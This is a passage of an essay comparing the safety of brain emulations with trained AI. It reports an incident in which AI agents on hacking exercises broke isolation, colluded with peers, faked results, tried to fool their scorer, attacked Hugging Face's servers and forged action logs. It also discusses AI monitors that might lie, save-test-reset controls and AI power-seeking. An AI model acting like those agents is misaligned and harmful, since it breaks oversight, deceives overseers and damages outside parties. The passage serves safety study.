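But learning from human text may also have given these systems something that Eth expected only from emulations. Language models can now use words such as "fairness" and "happiness" sensibly in new situations, without anyone having had to define them. Eth discussed proposals for AI to learn values by observing people and receiving their feedback. He thought the supply of data and feedback would limit this approach, and suggested that fast-thinking uploads could provide more. Developers have since made surprising progress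 using text that people had already written.

Current AI systems are also hard to place on the horizontal axis, because a language model can write much like a person while having little in common with a brain. An optimist could argue that this resemblance is enough, since a system that models human values well already has much of what an upload would inherit. That argument works only if a system that models human values also acts on them.

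### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is evidence against that assumption. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, through a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that would prove it had got in. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible.

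*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the research nonprofit METR, reconstructs what happened next. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the flags without solving the exercises. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their records and disqualify cheats, so they looked for ways to fool it. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, to find clues about the scorer. They succeeded in running their own code on its servers.

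In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task. They joined anyway because they expected the research on cheating to be broadly useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. But a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes an agent that judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

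So these agents could tell that the attack was wrong, but for most of them this did not determine what they did. One explanation is that a system learns what people value from text, but rewards for completing tasks have more influence on what it pursues. This is a guess, because the inquiry's agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

Some of the behaviour looks human. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the "collective", sometimes under pressure from others. People also do wrong out of loyalty to a group, and human text contains plenty of examples. If the agents learned this behaviour from that text, then training on human text has the same weakness as generic emulation, because it can reproduce any kind of human behaviour. But the agents might equally have learned it from rewards in later training.

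The incident is not representative of how AI systems behave. The agents were already doing hacking exercises, many had impossible ones, and most of those involved in the attack had joined a board full of advice on cheating. OpenAI itself called one of the models, an internal one, highly persistent. Still, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

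The agents reasoned in words, and the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of that reasoning. This is a practical advantage of present systems, since neither an emulation nor a brain-inspired AGI would necessarily leave such a record. But there was far too much text for people to read in the time available, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the team's admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, though all the fakes the team found were small tests.

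Brain-inspired AGI no longer looks clearly more dangerous than the systems companies are building now. The danger depends largely on what its makers train it on and what they reward. A cortex-like system trained on human text and rewarded for finishing tasks might know right from wrong about as well as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and be just as willing to ignore it. If it learned mainly from its own experience, it might lack even that knowledge, and people might be unable to read its reasoning. It could be safer than today's systems if its makers accurately reproduced human drives, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

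## What could go wrong with a faithful copy of a trustworthy person?

Suppose a laboratory copies Ruth, the nurse, perfectly, so that her upload responds and learns exactly as she would have. Ruth is honest and kind, and her colleagues would trust her with their children. But all the evidence for this comes from one woman working at ordinary speed among people who can sack her. Her upload might run as ten thousand copies, think faster than its employers and never grow old.

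Some of the dangers come from traits Ruth shares with other people, such as a need for company. Others arise because her upload is software, so any AI system poses them too.

### A workforce with one character

Scanning a human brain would cost billions of dollars, while copying the finished file would cost very little. *Replication Ethics* adds that any work to make a person's emulation run efficiently would also need doing only once. A population of emulations would therefore probably consist of many copies of a few people. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by such a population of emulations, or "ems". According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects companies to scan between a few hundred and a thousand people. He told Gizmodo that one could train an em to be a good lawyer and then make a billion copies.

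Copying one person concentrates the risk. Suppose that one in a hundred volunteers who pass every interview has a hidden flaw that stress or power would bring out. A company that uploads 1,000 different volunteers will get about ten flawed emulations, and the other 990 can report them. If it makes 1,000 copies of one volunteer, there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number is ten either way, but the police could handle ten flawed emulations, while a thousand with nobody to oppose them may be beyond anyone's control. However, the company can examine one volunteer much more thoroughly than a thousand.

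This danger comes entirely from being software, so a generic emulation would share it. Its makers would also have no original person whose life history they could search for the flaw.

### Copies that would die for one another

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group. He starts with how an employer could get more work out of the same hardware. People work much better when rested and interested, so the employer could save Ruth's state on her best morning, start a fresh copy from that file for every short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour.

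Most people would object to being one of the deleted copies, but some might not, because they regarded the remaining copies as themselves or cared more about a shared cause. Their lineage could undercut everyone else's and would come to dominate an unregulated market. Even a selfish person might found such a lineage. If she is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other as much as about itself, and she may arrange training to ensure this.

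Shulman's main worry is political. A government could staff its entire army, bureaucracy and police force with copies made from one saved file, replacing old copies with fresh ones before their views could drift. There could be as many of these copies as there are other residents. The government might use them to protect a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent. Tyrants have had to worry that some soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd, but copies of one soldier would probably all make the same choice.

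He also imagines a war in which striking first destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a group that thinks of deletion as routine might accept the losses and rebuild from saved files.

The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Rival states could staff inspection teams with copies from each side and reset them afterwards, so no inspector would carry military secrets home.

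Identical copies won't always cooperate. Two copies of Ruth would remember the same husband and house, and each might want them for herself. Shulman's argument still holds, because it requires only that a few lineages be self-sacrificing and that the market reward them.

The danger comes partly from loyalty, which is a human trait, and partly from exact sameness, which is a result of being software. But it can arise without an emulated brain. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inclined to help their "peers", though they hadn't copied anyone's loyalties. Copies of a generic emulation could form such groups as easily as copies of Ruth.

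### What one mind would cost to run

Running many copies would take a lot of computing hardware. One emulation would occupy an estimated 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, according to the 2026 memo that calls the safety case for emulation weak. Memory is the main constraint, because each chip holds 80 gigabytes and the state of all the synapses would fill roughly 1 to 3.5 petabytes, depending on how many weak synapses modellers can leave out. The central estimate is 20,000 chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour at an hourly rate of $2 per chip.

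| Copies of Ruth | H100-class chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| 50 | 1 million | $2 million |
| 10,000 | 200 million | $400 million |
| 1 billion | 20 trillion | $40 trillion |

The memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. If all of them ran emulations, they could run 2,000 at the end of 2026 and 5,000 a year later. These numbers may be too high, because the memo assumes software that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, instead of 10,000 times a second. Nobody has shown how well this works across thousands of chips. Without it, each emulation would need 400,000 to a million H100-equivalents.

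Speed has a separate limit. The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and every chip has to finish one step before any chip starts the next. At five times human speed, each step can take at most 20 microseconds. Each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to update them, leaving about nine to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, each step can take at most ten microseconds, which is too short even for the updates.

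The memo therefore gives about five times human speed as the maximum for a fleet of 20,000 chips. An owner could run the same brain faster by spreading it over more chips, at a higher price per hour. At a hundred times human speed, a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message's round trip across the network, and adding chips would no longer increase the speed.

Hanson's typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person, so it would have about 2.7 years of experience a day (Reason says more than three). At that speed, each step of the emulation would last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels about 20 metres through an optical fibre.

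Hanson and the memo differ on whether adding hardware keeps making an em faster. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains part of Hanson's reasoning. Slowing an em down saves on computing but not on memory, so it stops being worthwhile once memory is the larger cost. Hanson's middle estimate is that this happens at about one ten-billionth of human speed. At ordinary speeds, then, memory adds little to the cost in his account, and an hour of thought costs about the same whether the em does it quickly or slowly. In the memo, memory already determines how many chips are needed at human speed, and the network soon limits further speedup. Hanson assumes mature hardware from some later decade, while the memo uses prices for chips that companies can rent now. Machines with memory and processing much closer together would move the answer towards Hanson's.

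Compression could change it sooner, if engineers trained a smaller neural network to reproduce what the full emulation does. The memo cites an estimate by Joe Carlsmith that about 10^15 operations a second would be enough for the brain's cognitive work, hundreds of times fewer than the full emulation needs. One H100 can perform roughly that many at its peak, in the kind of arithmetic neural networks use. If the memory requirement shrank as well, a compressed Ruth might run on a handful of chips, and ten thousand copies would fit into one large data centre.

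But compressing an emulation means training a substitute for it, so the earlier doubts about trained parts apply here too. The memo's author thinks a compressed model could probably capture someone's next few seconds but is much less confident that it could capture how that person changes over months. The copies cheap enough to make in large numbers would therefore be the least likely to share Ruth's character. Makers of a generic emulation would have less reason to avoid compression, since they aren't trying to copy a particular person.

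### Stealing a mind

Someone who copied Ruth's file would have a skilled worker who knew all her secrets, and if they could also steal processor time, they could run her without paying. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the risk depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal.

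The balance also affects whether developers should publish their software. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if defenders can secure the computers it runs on, and possibly more dangerous if they can't. In 2014 they leaned towards thinking defenders could, and tentatively recommended open research. The attack on Hugging Face is some reason to be less hopeful about security.

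Thieves would have a strong motive to steal the emulation. Shulman points out that emulated labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than any program does today, so pirated workers would save a company far more than pirated software does.

For now, an emulation's size would make it hard to steal. Sending 3.5 petabytes over a 100-gigabit connection takes more than three days, and the thief would then need thousands of closely connected chips. Hijacked home computers couldn't stay synchronized, so the plausible thieves are governments and large companies, at least until somebody compresses the model. Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came while processors were slow, because its effects would be more gradual, and at the memo's prices it would start that way.

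Attackers could also practise on a stolen copy. They could try one lie or threat after another, restarting the copy each time, until they found one that worked, then use it on the real upload or the living Ruth. She could do little to prevent this by herself. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a problem of designing institutions than of individual ethics.

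Someone could steal the copy because it is software, and could then manipulate it because its mind is human. A generic emulation would be vulnerable to both, though it would have no real person's secrets to give away.

### Editing herself

An upload could request changes to its mind that no surgeon could make, and its owner could make such changes without its permission. Shulman describes altering the software to mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. He expects most altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill, but a laboratory could delete those and copy the few that worked better. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program too tangled to improve one part at a time, and warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

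Eth expects uploads to refuse changes that would turn them into people they didn't want to be. This protects better against large changes than against small ones. Ruth might agree to need less sleep, and later to be less upset when a patient dies. After each change, the altered Ruth would decide whether to accept the next one. If every change had a 2% chance of damaging her values in a way she couldn't notice, the chance of damage after fifty changes would be about 64%.

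The uploaded person could keep an unedited copy of herself to review every proposed edit, which no biological person can do. But a company racing its competitors might overrule that copy, and Shulman expects competition to push developers towards risky changes. Expense would slow developers down, because trying out edits on 1,000 copies for a week would cost about $6.7 billion at the memo's central price.

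The copy is software, so it can be edited this way, but it works like a human brain, which makes the results hard to predict. Both are true of a generic emulation, and its makers might have fewer scruples about editing it because they would not be trying to preserve a particular person like Ruth.

### Isolation and power

Ruth needs company, so her upload would too. A generic emulation with working human drives would also need company, but it would have no family to visit. *Uploading Brain into Computer* recommends uploading several people from different cultures so that none of them goes through it alone. At the memo's prices, each companion would add another $40,000 an hour.

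Speed would make the isolation worse. If a friend took ten seconds to answer, the wait would feel like 50 seconds to Ruth at five times human speed and nearly three hours at a thousand times. Very fast uploads would talk mostly to one another. If Ruth's judgement began to get worse, the only people she could easily ask would be other uploads, many of them perhaps copies of her who were making the same mistake.

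Her record is also weak evidence of how she would use power, since she has never had much of it. People who seemed decent have become cruel or self-serving in office. Any human emulation would have that weakness, whether or not it copied a particular person. *Uploading Brain into Computer* calls it highly probable that an immortal upload would at some point turn on its creators, but doesn't explain why.

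A better reason for concern is that software removes some of the usual limits on human rulers, who age and die and depend on other people to carry out their orders. An upload doesn't age and could give the important jobs to its own copies. AGI built from scratch might have no taste for status or flattery, but it could still seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal.

### Choosing the first person

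*Uploading Brain into Computer* proposes a selection process based partly on how NASA chose its first astronauts. The project would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65. It would reject people with serious brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violence, as well as its own researchers and their relatives, who might feel pressure to take part. The remaining applicants would take personality tests that were deliberately long and a little tedious, to deter those who weren't committed. Finalists would then live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford.

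Living with candidates for months should expose those who are merely good at interviews, but it would show only how they behave when they are being observed and have no power. The paper also favours someone passive and averse to conflict, which is odd because an emulation's owner might order it to do something wrong. The paper's suggestion to upload a team of AI safety researchers together, so that the others can check any emulation that goes rogue, more directly addresses the risk that an emulation misuses its power.

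Eth is fairly hopeful that the first people uploaded would be ethical. He thinks more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, and that the first choices would attract a lot of public debate. But he admits that unethical people might find the means to upload themselves.

### What a market would choose

Later choices about whom to copy might depend on profit. In *The Age of Em*, copying drives wages down almost to the cost of running an em (an emulated person), so ems work most of the time. Most are temporary copies that are deleted after a short task. Employers copy the workers who earn them the most, and Eth accepts that this would probably outweigh any early preference for ethical people.

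Selection among her copies could undo Ruth's good character even if she were the only person available to copy. The copies would have different experiences, and some would learn to finish more work by spending less time comforting patients. If managers made each new batch from the copies that finished the most work, every batch would start out a little less like the nurse the project had chosen, even though none of the copies had decided to become callous.

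Another lineage could also crowd hers out. Suppose one emulation in a thousand is a copy of a more ruthless worker, and the ratio of those copies to the rest grows by 10% each month. They would make up half the population in about six years, even though no individual had changed.

Writers disagree about what kind of character employers would favour. According to Eth, Hanson expects emulations to be smarter and more patient than most people today and, on weaker evidence, more trustworthy and law-abiding. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in Econlib (2016) that employers would mostly copy "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If Caplan is right, emulations are less likely to revolt, but their owners are more likely to misuse them, because workers who never complain won't refuse a bad order. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a bleaker possibility,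 in which competition continues to produce complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates the kinds of beings we care about.

None of this can begin while an emulation costs $40,000 an hour. At five times human speed, an hour's worth of Ruth's work would still cost $8,000. According to the memo, a senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the price of emulation would have to fall by a factor of 40 before employers had any reason to copy her. Hanson's scenario also assumes that nobody builds a cheaper AGI in the meantime.

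If emulations did become cheap, generic ones would be under the same selection pressure. An AGI built from scratch could be too, because selection requires only that copies differ in how profitable they are.

### Why a first upload would be easier to stop

A first upload would start at the level of the person copied. Eth argues that it would probably improve itself slowly, so people should have time to stop it. An AGI built from scratch has no set starting level, and Eth thinks it might already be far more capable than any human when it first runs and might quickly take over.

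He wrote before anyone could see how trained AI systems would develop. They have improved incrementally over several years, so the first AGI may exceed human ability by less than he feared. But its developers could immediately run a great many copies. The memo estimates that a copy of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so the 20,000 H100s needed for one Ruth could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. Most of the dangers of mass copying would therefore arise with AGI built from scratch long before they arose with faithful uploads.

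An upload that needs 20,000 closely connected chips would be hard to hide. Its owner could stop it by cutting the power to one data centre, and it would have very few other places to run. A rogue AGI that needed only 16 chips could have copies in hundreds of buildings.

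## Can emulations be tested and restrained without wronging them?

Cutting the power would stop a dangerous upload, but if the upload is conscious, shutting it down might wrong it. Many of the tests that a laboratory would run to find out whether the upload is dangerous might wrong it too.

### What could testers check?

Ruth's makers could test her upload much as psychologists test people. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a large battery of tests covering memory, attention, planning, language and social understanding, plus questions about personal memories. In one standard test, the person sees the word "red" printed in green ink and has to name the colour of the ink. The upload should match the original's scores, good or bad, so if Ruth was dyslexic, her upload should be too.

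Linssen and Koene think a comprehensive battery of tests is necessary but not sufficient. They also expect uploading to change people's personalities and goals, so an odd result could come from a copying error or from an understandable reaction to waking up as software. They suggest testing immediately after the upload, before the person has time to change. Copying errors are easiest to find then, but such early tests reveal little about how the upload will cope with its new life.

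A generic emulation has no original, so testers could instead compare it with what Linssen and Koene call "stereotyped brains", but being typical wouldn't make it trustworthy. Developers of AGI built from scratch can examine its internal states, retrain it when it misbehaves and draw on years of similar work on earlier systems.

Eth's view that psychology and psychiatry make emulations easier to screen holds only for an accurate copy. According to the 2026 memo, AI systems are easier to inspect, because researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and because they will have put much more effort into aligning and testing AI by the time emulations arrive. This argument assumes that emulation will come late and that seeing a model's internal states helps people understand them.

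An emulation's owner could record every simulated neuron, which nobody can do in a living head, but access isn't the real difference. Linssen and Koene note that researchers can't yet generally decode what a pattern of spikes means, and that at first they would have very few emulations to practise on. The advantage Eth describes is therefore real but limited. A psychiatrist would know what to ask Ruth, but according to the memo, even a perfect copy probably wouldn't stay trustworthy in circumstances as unusual as an upload's.

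### Save, test, reset

Because uploads are software, they can also be tested in ways that people can't. Salamon suggested testing an upload, restarting it from the beginning and testing it again, then placing it in a carefully limited role. She illustrated this with the Panopticon, a prison design that lets a guard watch any inmate at any time, and acknowledged that the picture was dystopian. She argued that a structure made of such roles could be predictable even if the individuals in it weren't.

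A laboratory might save a copy of Ruth's upload, run her in a simulated ward with the drug cabinet unlocked, and watch what she does. It would then restore the saved copy and try a different temptation. If she would do something dangerous in 1% of such situations, 300 independent trials would have a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If each trial took an hour, all 300 would cost $12 million at the memo's price of $40,000 an hour.

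For real work, the laboratory could use short-lived copies like those Shulman describes, showing each one a single patient's notes and ending the run once it had given its advice. A copy that lasts an hour has little time to form a plan, and it can pass information to later copies only through its advice. It also can't learn from one job to the next, so this arrangement would suit routine questions better than months of research.

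Salamon herself warns that moral objections might prevent this kind of control. Each trial works only if the upload believes the temptation is real, and it ends by erasing everything the upload experienced during it.

### What the tests would do to a person

An upload's human mind would make it easier to screen, but it is also the main reason to think that screening could wrong the upload. In *Human Brain Surrogates Research*, Greely describes a similar dilemma in work on lab-grown brain tissue and genetically edited animals. If a model resembles the human brain too closely, it may deserve some of the protections that keep scientists from experimenting on people.

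Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, turn this dilemma into an argument about AI safety. Their fictional Emma is a generic emulation that begins as a barely coherent average of thousands of volunteers' scans, made by a company. She needs the equivalent of several million years of processing to reach a state like dreaming or psychosis, and another million or so to think clearly. The company then aligns her goals with human values. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that the company plausibly commits, six of which come directly from safety measures.

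| What the company does | Why | The wrong to Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes versions that fail | To get rid of unwanted goals | Destruction |
| Lets her think she has escaped | To see what she does when she feels free | Deception |
| Monitors her thoughts | To catch plans she hasn't acted on | Surveillance |
| Adjusts her until unwanted thoughts stop | To change her goals | Brainwashing |
| Keeps her in a sealed virtual world | To prevent a real escape | Confinement |
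| Holds back some of her abilities | To limit the harm she could do | Stunting |

The company also creates her for its own purposes, makes her suffer, works her without fair pay and gives her no political voice.

Bradley and Saad don't present the story as a forecast, and no laboratory could afford anything like it with a first emulation. One stage lasts about ten million subjective years, which would cost about $700 trillion at the memo's lowest price of $8,000 per hour of Ruth's thought. The story is set in 2080, when computing may be far cheaper. An early project would have to do much less testing, so it would harm the emulation less but also learn less about it.

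The company might plead self-defence. Bradley and Saad reply that it deleted many Emmas before they could threaten anyone, and that the company had created the danger. It might instead give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh the harm. But having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't excuse punching her, an example they take from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Nor does pleasure for a later Emma make up for deleting an earlier one. The company might also argue that a less ethical rival would otherwise succeed first, but if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they feared.

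Their argument about confinement seems weaker. They compare Emma to an innocent prisoner, but a traveller in quarantine may be a closer match. Most people accept that a government may confine an innocent traveller who might carry a deadly infection, as long as the confinement is short and open to review. By that standard, a laboratory could keep an upload in a sealed virtual world temporarily but not permanently. The laboratory's case is still weaker than the government's, because the laboratory created the risk itself.

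Bradley and Saad don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible. They want developers to hold off creating minds like Emma's until they have resolved these problems.

### Who could agree to it?

Ruth could agree to the tests before her scan, and even to some deception, as patients in a drug trial accept that they may get a placebo. But an upload who remembers agreeing will suspect that the unlocked cabinet is a test. Bradley and Saad note that developers might want an emulation to stay unsure whether it is still in training, because it would then have a reason to behave well after its release. But its good behaviour would be weaker evidence of good character.

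Resetting also lets a laboratory get around a refusal. Volunteers in medical research can usually withdraw whenever they like. But if Ruth's upload says on Thursday that she has had enough, the laboratory can restore Monday's file, in which she is still willing, and could continue this way for years. A fairer rule would require the laboratory to stop running similar tests from a file once any copy made from it refuses, though one refusal among 300 copies could then end the programme.

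Nobody can ask a generic emulation for permission before it exists. Bradley and Saad call this a "start-up problem", because the company would have to shape Emma's mind before she could consent to this. The volunteers who agree to the use of their scans can't consent for her, because she would be a different person.

The makers might try to build a mind that wants what they plan to do to it. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that joyfully plunges into the sun because its makers gave it that desire. Bradley and Saad doubt that creating Sun Probe would be acceptable. Even if it would be, nobody could simply write such a desire into Emma at the start, so the company would have to instil it through the same training that the company was trying to justify.

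Children don't consent to being born either, but good parents act for the child's sake. An independent guardian with the power to halt tests could partly fill that role for a generic emulation. Bradley and Saad discuss having a welfare officer at the company but consider this far from sufficient.

AGI built from scratch can't consent in advance either, and Bradley and Saad extend their argument to the near-term successors of today's AI systems. The case that such a system has interests is less direct, because it doesn't share the structure of a brain we know to be conscious.

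### The versions that fail

Ruth's consent to testing the finished upload may not cover earlier attempts. An early copy might be in constant panic, or not remember agreeing. She could leave instructions about when to stop a damaged copy, as some people do in case they develop dementia. A generic emulation can't leave instructions for its own failed versions, and more versions may fail because its makers have no single working brain to imitate.

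Animal emulations will probably come before human ones. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports Sandberg's view that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. He also suggests giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, according to Gizmodo. That would spare them pain, but a test on a drugged mouse may not show how an undrugged one would behave.

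Inverse quotes Sandberg as saying of human emulations, "We don’t want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." He also worries about failed emulations that survive. If it would be wrong to switch off a biological patient, he argues, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. A project could end up with many incurable emulated "patients", each of which would cost about $350 million a year to run at the memo's price. Linssen and Koene want the law to specify who is liable for such defects, including any damage that builds up when an operator runs someone at too low a fidelity for too long.

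A laboratory could pause a damaged emulation, which a hospital can't do with a patient. At the memo's price for cloud storage, $20 a terabyte each month, storing 3.5 petabytes would cost $70,000 a month, less than the cost of running the emulation for two hours. A paused emulation wouldn't suffer, and somebody might later learn how to repair it. But the laboratory could also leave it paused forever. Bradley and Saad raise the same problem about backups, asking what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed them.

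Copies make it harder to count the harm. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether running exactly the same conscious life *N* times is worth about *N* times as much as running it once, or about the same. The same question arises for suffering. If a thousand identical runs of a painful test count as one harm, a laboratory could repeat the test without doing any more wrong, but it would learn nothing, because a deterministic program with identical inputs gives the same result every time. To learn anything new, the laboratory has to vary the test, and then each copy has an experience of its own.

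### If the emulation feels nothing

Most of these objections depend on the emulation having experiences, which it wouldn't have if consciousness requires biology. *Replication Ethics* says that unconscious emulations would presumably not matter morally. If so, a laboratory could test, reset and delete them without wronging them. But philosophers disagree about which criteria give a being moral status. Linssen and Koene mention several, including having a concept of oneself and acting on one's own motives, and an unconscious emulation might meet both of these.

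Asking the upload wouldn't settle whether it was conscious or whether Ruth had survived, because an accurate copy would say whatever Ruth would. Bradley and Saad also point out that developers have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is easier than preventing suffering.

Bradley and Saad therefore argue from uncertainty. They think it reasonable to put the probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more, and unreasonable to put the probability that her interests matter at least as much as an ordinary human's below 1%. Even at 1%, they argue, the expected harm would be enormous, because ten million subjective years of testing would be equivalent to 100,000 years of testing someone who certainly had such interests. That figure is so large mostly because their story involves so much testing. If a laboratory tested one emulation for a year at five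 times human speed, the same 1% would give the equivalent of about 18 days.

They also argue, without relying on the scale, that people would never accept a 1% risk of serious harm from an airline or a drinks company. By that standard, a laboratory would need a strong justification for a painful test even if it thought the emulation probably felt nothing.

Too much caution about hurting emulations could also do harm. An unconscious emulation could be just as dangerous to people as a conscious one, so a laboratory that skipped a necessary test to avoid hurting it might put the public at risk without preventing any suffering.

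## Does research towards emulation speed up other AI?

An emulation project could do harm without ever finishing an emulation if AI companies used what it learned. This is the main objection in the 2026 post arguing that emulation research does more harm than good. Its author thinks running a true human emulation would probably be worth the risk, but still opposes the research. The argument has five steps.

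1. Progress will be gradual. Scans and neuron models will improve by degrees, and the parts of the brain that are hardest to study will hold out for a long time.
2. Partial emulations will therefore come before whole ones. A partial emulation reproduces some of the brain's useful mechanisms but not a whole human mind. It need not talk or think, and even a model of one neuron that stayed accurate over long periods would count.
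3. Some partial emulations will be useful for building AI. A whole emulation needs everything that makes human brains capable, so a project that is close to finishing one must already have much of it working on a computer.
4. AI developers will take the useful parts. They have the money and the practice to do so, and they can train whatever is missing without caring whether the result is human.
5. A project therefore does harm unless it succeeds completely, and most projects that make progress will stop short of that.

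The first two steps are hard to dispute. They would fail only if researchers worked for years with almost no usable data and then got all of it at once.

The third step is less secure. Working models of the fly brain have existed since 2024, and their most visible use outside neuroscience has been hobbyists' game-playing demonstrations. But those models hold their synapses fixed, so they do not model learning. The argument is about partial emulations that learn, and nobody has yet built one that learns as a brain does.

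Supporters of emulation sometimes reply that AI companies are progressing rapidly without learning from the brain. The post argues that people who want uploads to protect us from dangerous AI must think an upload could do something that AI can't. If they are right, the project will have put that ability into a computer, and somebody else could take it before the upload is finished.

This is a good answer to people who want uploads for their intelligence. It is a weaker answer to people who want them for the uploads' values, because an upload might be easier to trust than existing AI without being any cleverer. In that case, an unfinished version would offer AI companies little they didn't already have.

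### Secrecy and blind copying

A project could try to keep everything secret until it had produced an upload. According to the post, this is implausible for an effort that would take many years and a large staff. People change jobs and take methods with them. Rivals can also gain a lot just from learning that an approach works, because they then know to fund it. Secrecy would also slow the project down by cutting its researchers off from outsiders who might spot their mistakes.

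With a scanner that recorded every atom, a team could also, in principle, copy a brain and run the copy without understanding what any part did, then destroy everything if the copy failed. No real project could work at that level of detail, so its modellers would have to decide what to leave out, test their models on small pieces of brain and fill the gaps by training. Each of these steps could produce a partial emulation.

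Even if researchers were perfectly disciplined about not seeking or sharing an understanding of how the brain works, their tools would still exist. A team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, and so can anyone who obtains its methods.

A small piece of an emulated brain would be much cheaper to run than the whole, and easier to steal. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows 20,000 chips for a whole brain, so one chip could hold about 60 cubic millimetres of it, for $2 an hour. A company could try thousands of variations of a piece for less than it would cost to run one upload for a day.

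Starting with animals doesn't remove the problem either. An emulated mouse is unlikely to take over anything, but the post warns that somebody could enlarge its cortex many times over and train it. Nobody knows how capable the result would be.

Leaving out the update rules would withhold the part AI developers most want, but the emulation would then be useless for long research projects.

### Has AI borrowed much from the brain so far?

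Few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI. The memo lists 20 major innovations in AI and attributes two of them directly to neuroscience. These are the original idea of an artificial neural network and the convolutional network, which dates from 1989 and looks for the same patterns in every part of an image. Five more have a weak connection to neuroscience, and the other 13, including the transformers behind today's language models, have none.

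In at least one well-known case, AI researchers developed a method before neuroscientists found its counterpart in the brain. In 1988, Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the differences between its successive predictions. Neuroscientists found something similar in the brain's dopamine signals nearly a decade later.

According to the post, other AI research has taken little from brain emulation because brain emulation hasn't got very far. If this is right, we can't use the record to predict what would happen near the end of a successful project.

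Some spillover has come through software rather than ideas about the brain. Google's brain-mapping team developed TensorStore, a program for storing and managing enormous datasets. According to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, machine-learning developers now use it widely. TensorStore probably hasn't brought AGI much closer, since companies with that much data would have written something similar themselves.

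### A company looking for the brain's algorithm

At least one well-funded company now intends to turn brain research into AI. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded the company, Flourish, in 2025. By early June 2026 it had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*.

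Flourish's main stated aim is to save energy. It says a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and it hopes to cut its models' power use more than tenfold. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* describes the company's plan to design new AI architectures using neuroscience and connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring. Flourish will have its own laboratory with electron microscopes. Part of its work there will focus on cortical columns, groups of neurons that may play a key role in how the cortex processes information.

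The post against emulation research attributes a larger ambition to Flourish, quoting one of its neuroscientists as wanting to collect data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. A company could save energy without finding such an algorithm. But Deutscher also reports that Flourish plans to offer a "model that can learn continuously" on consumer devices. Good update rules, the hardest part of emulation research, would provide continuous learning, so Flourish would have an obvious use for them.

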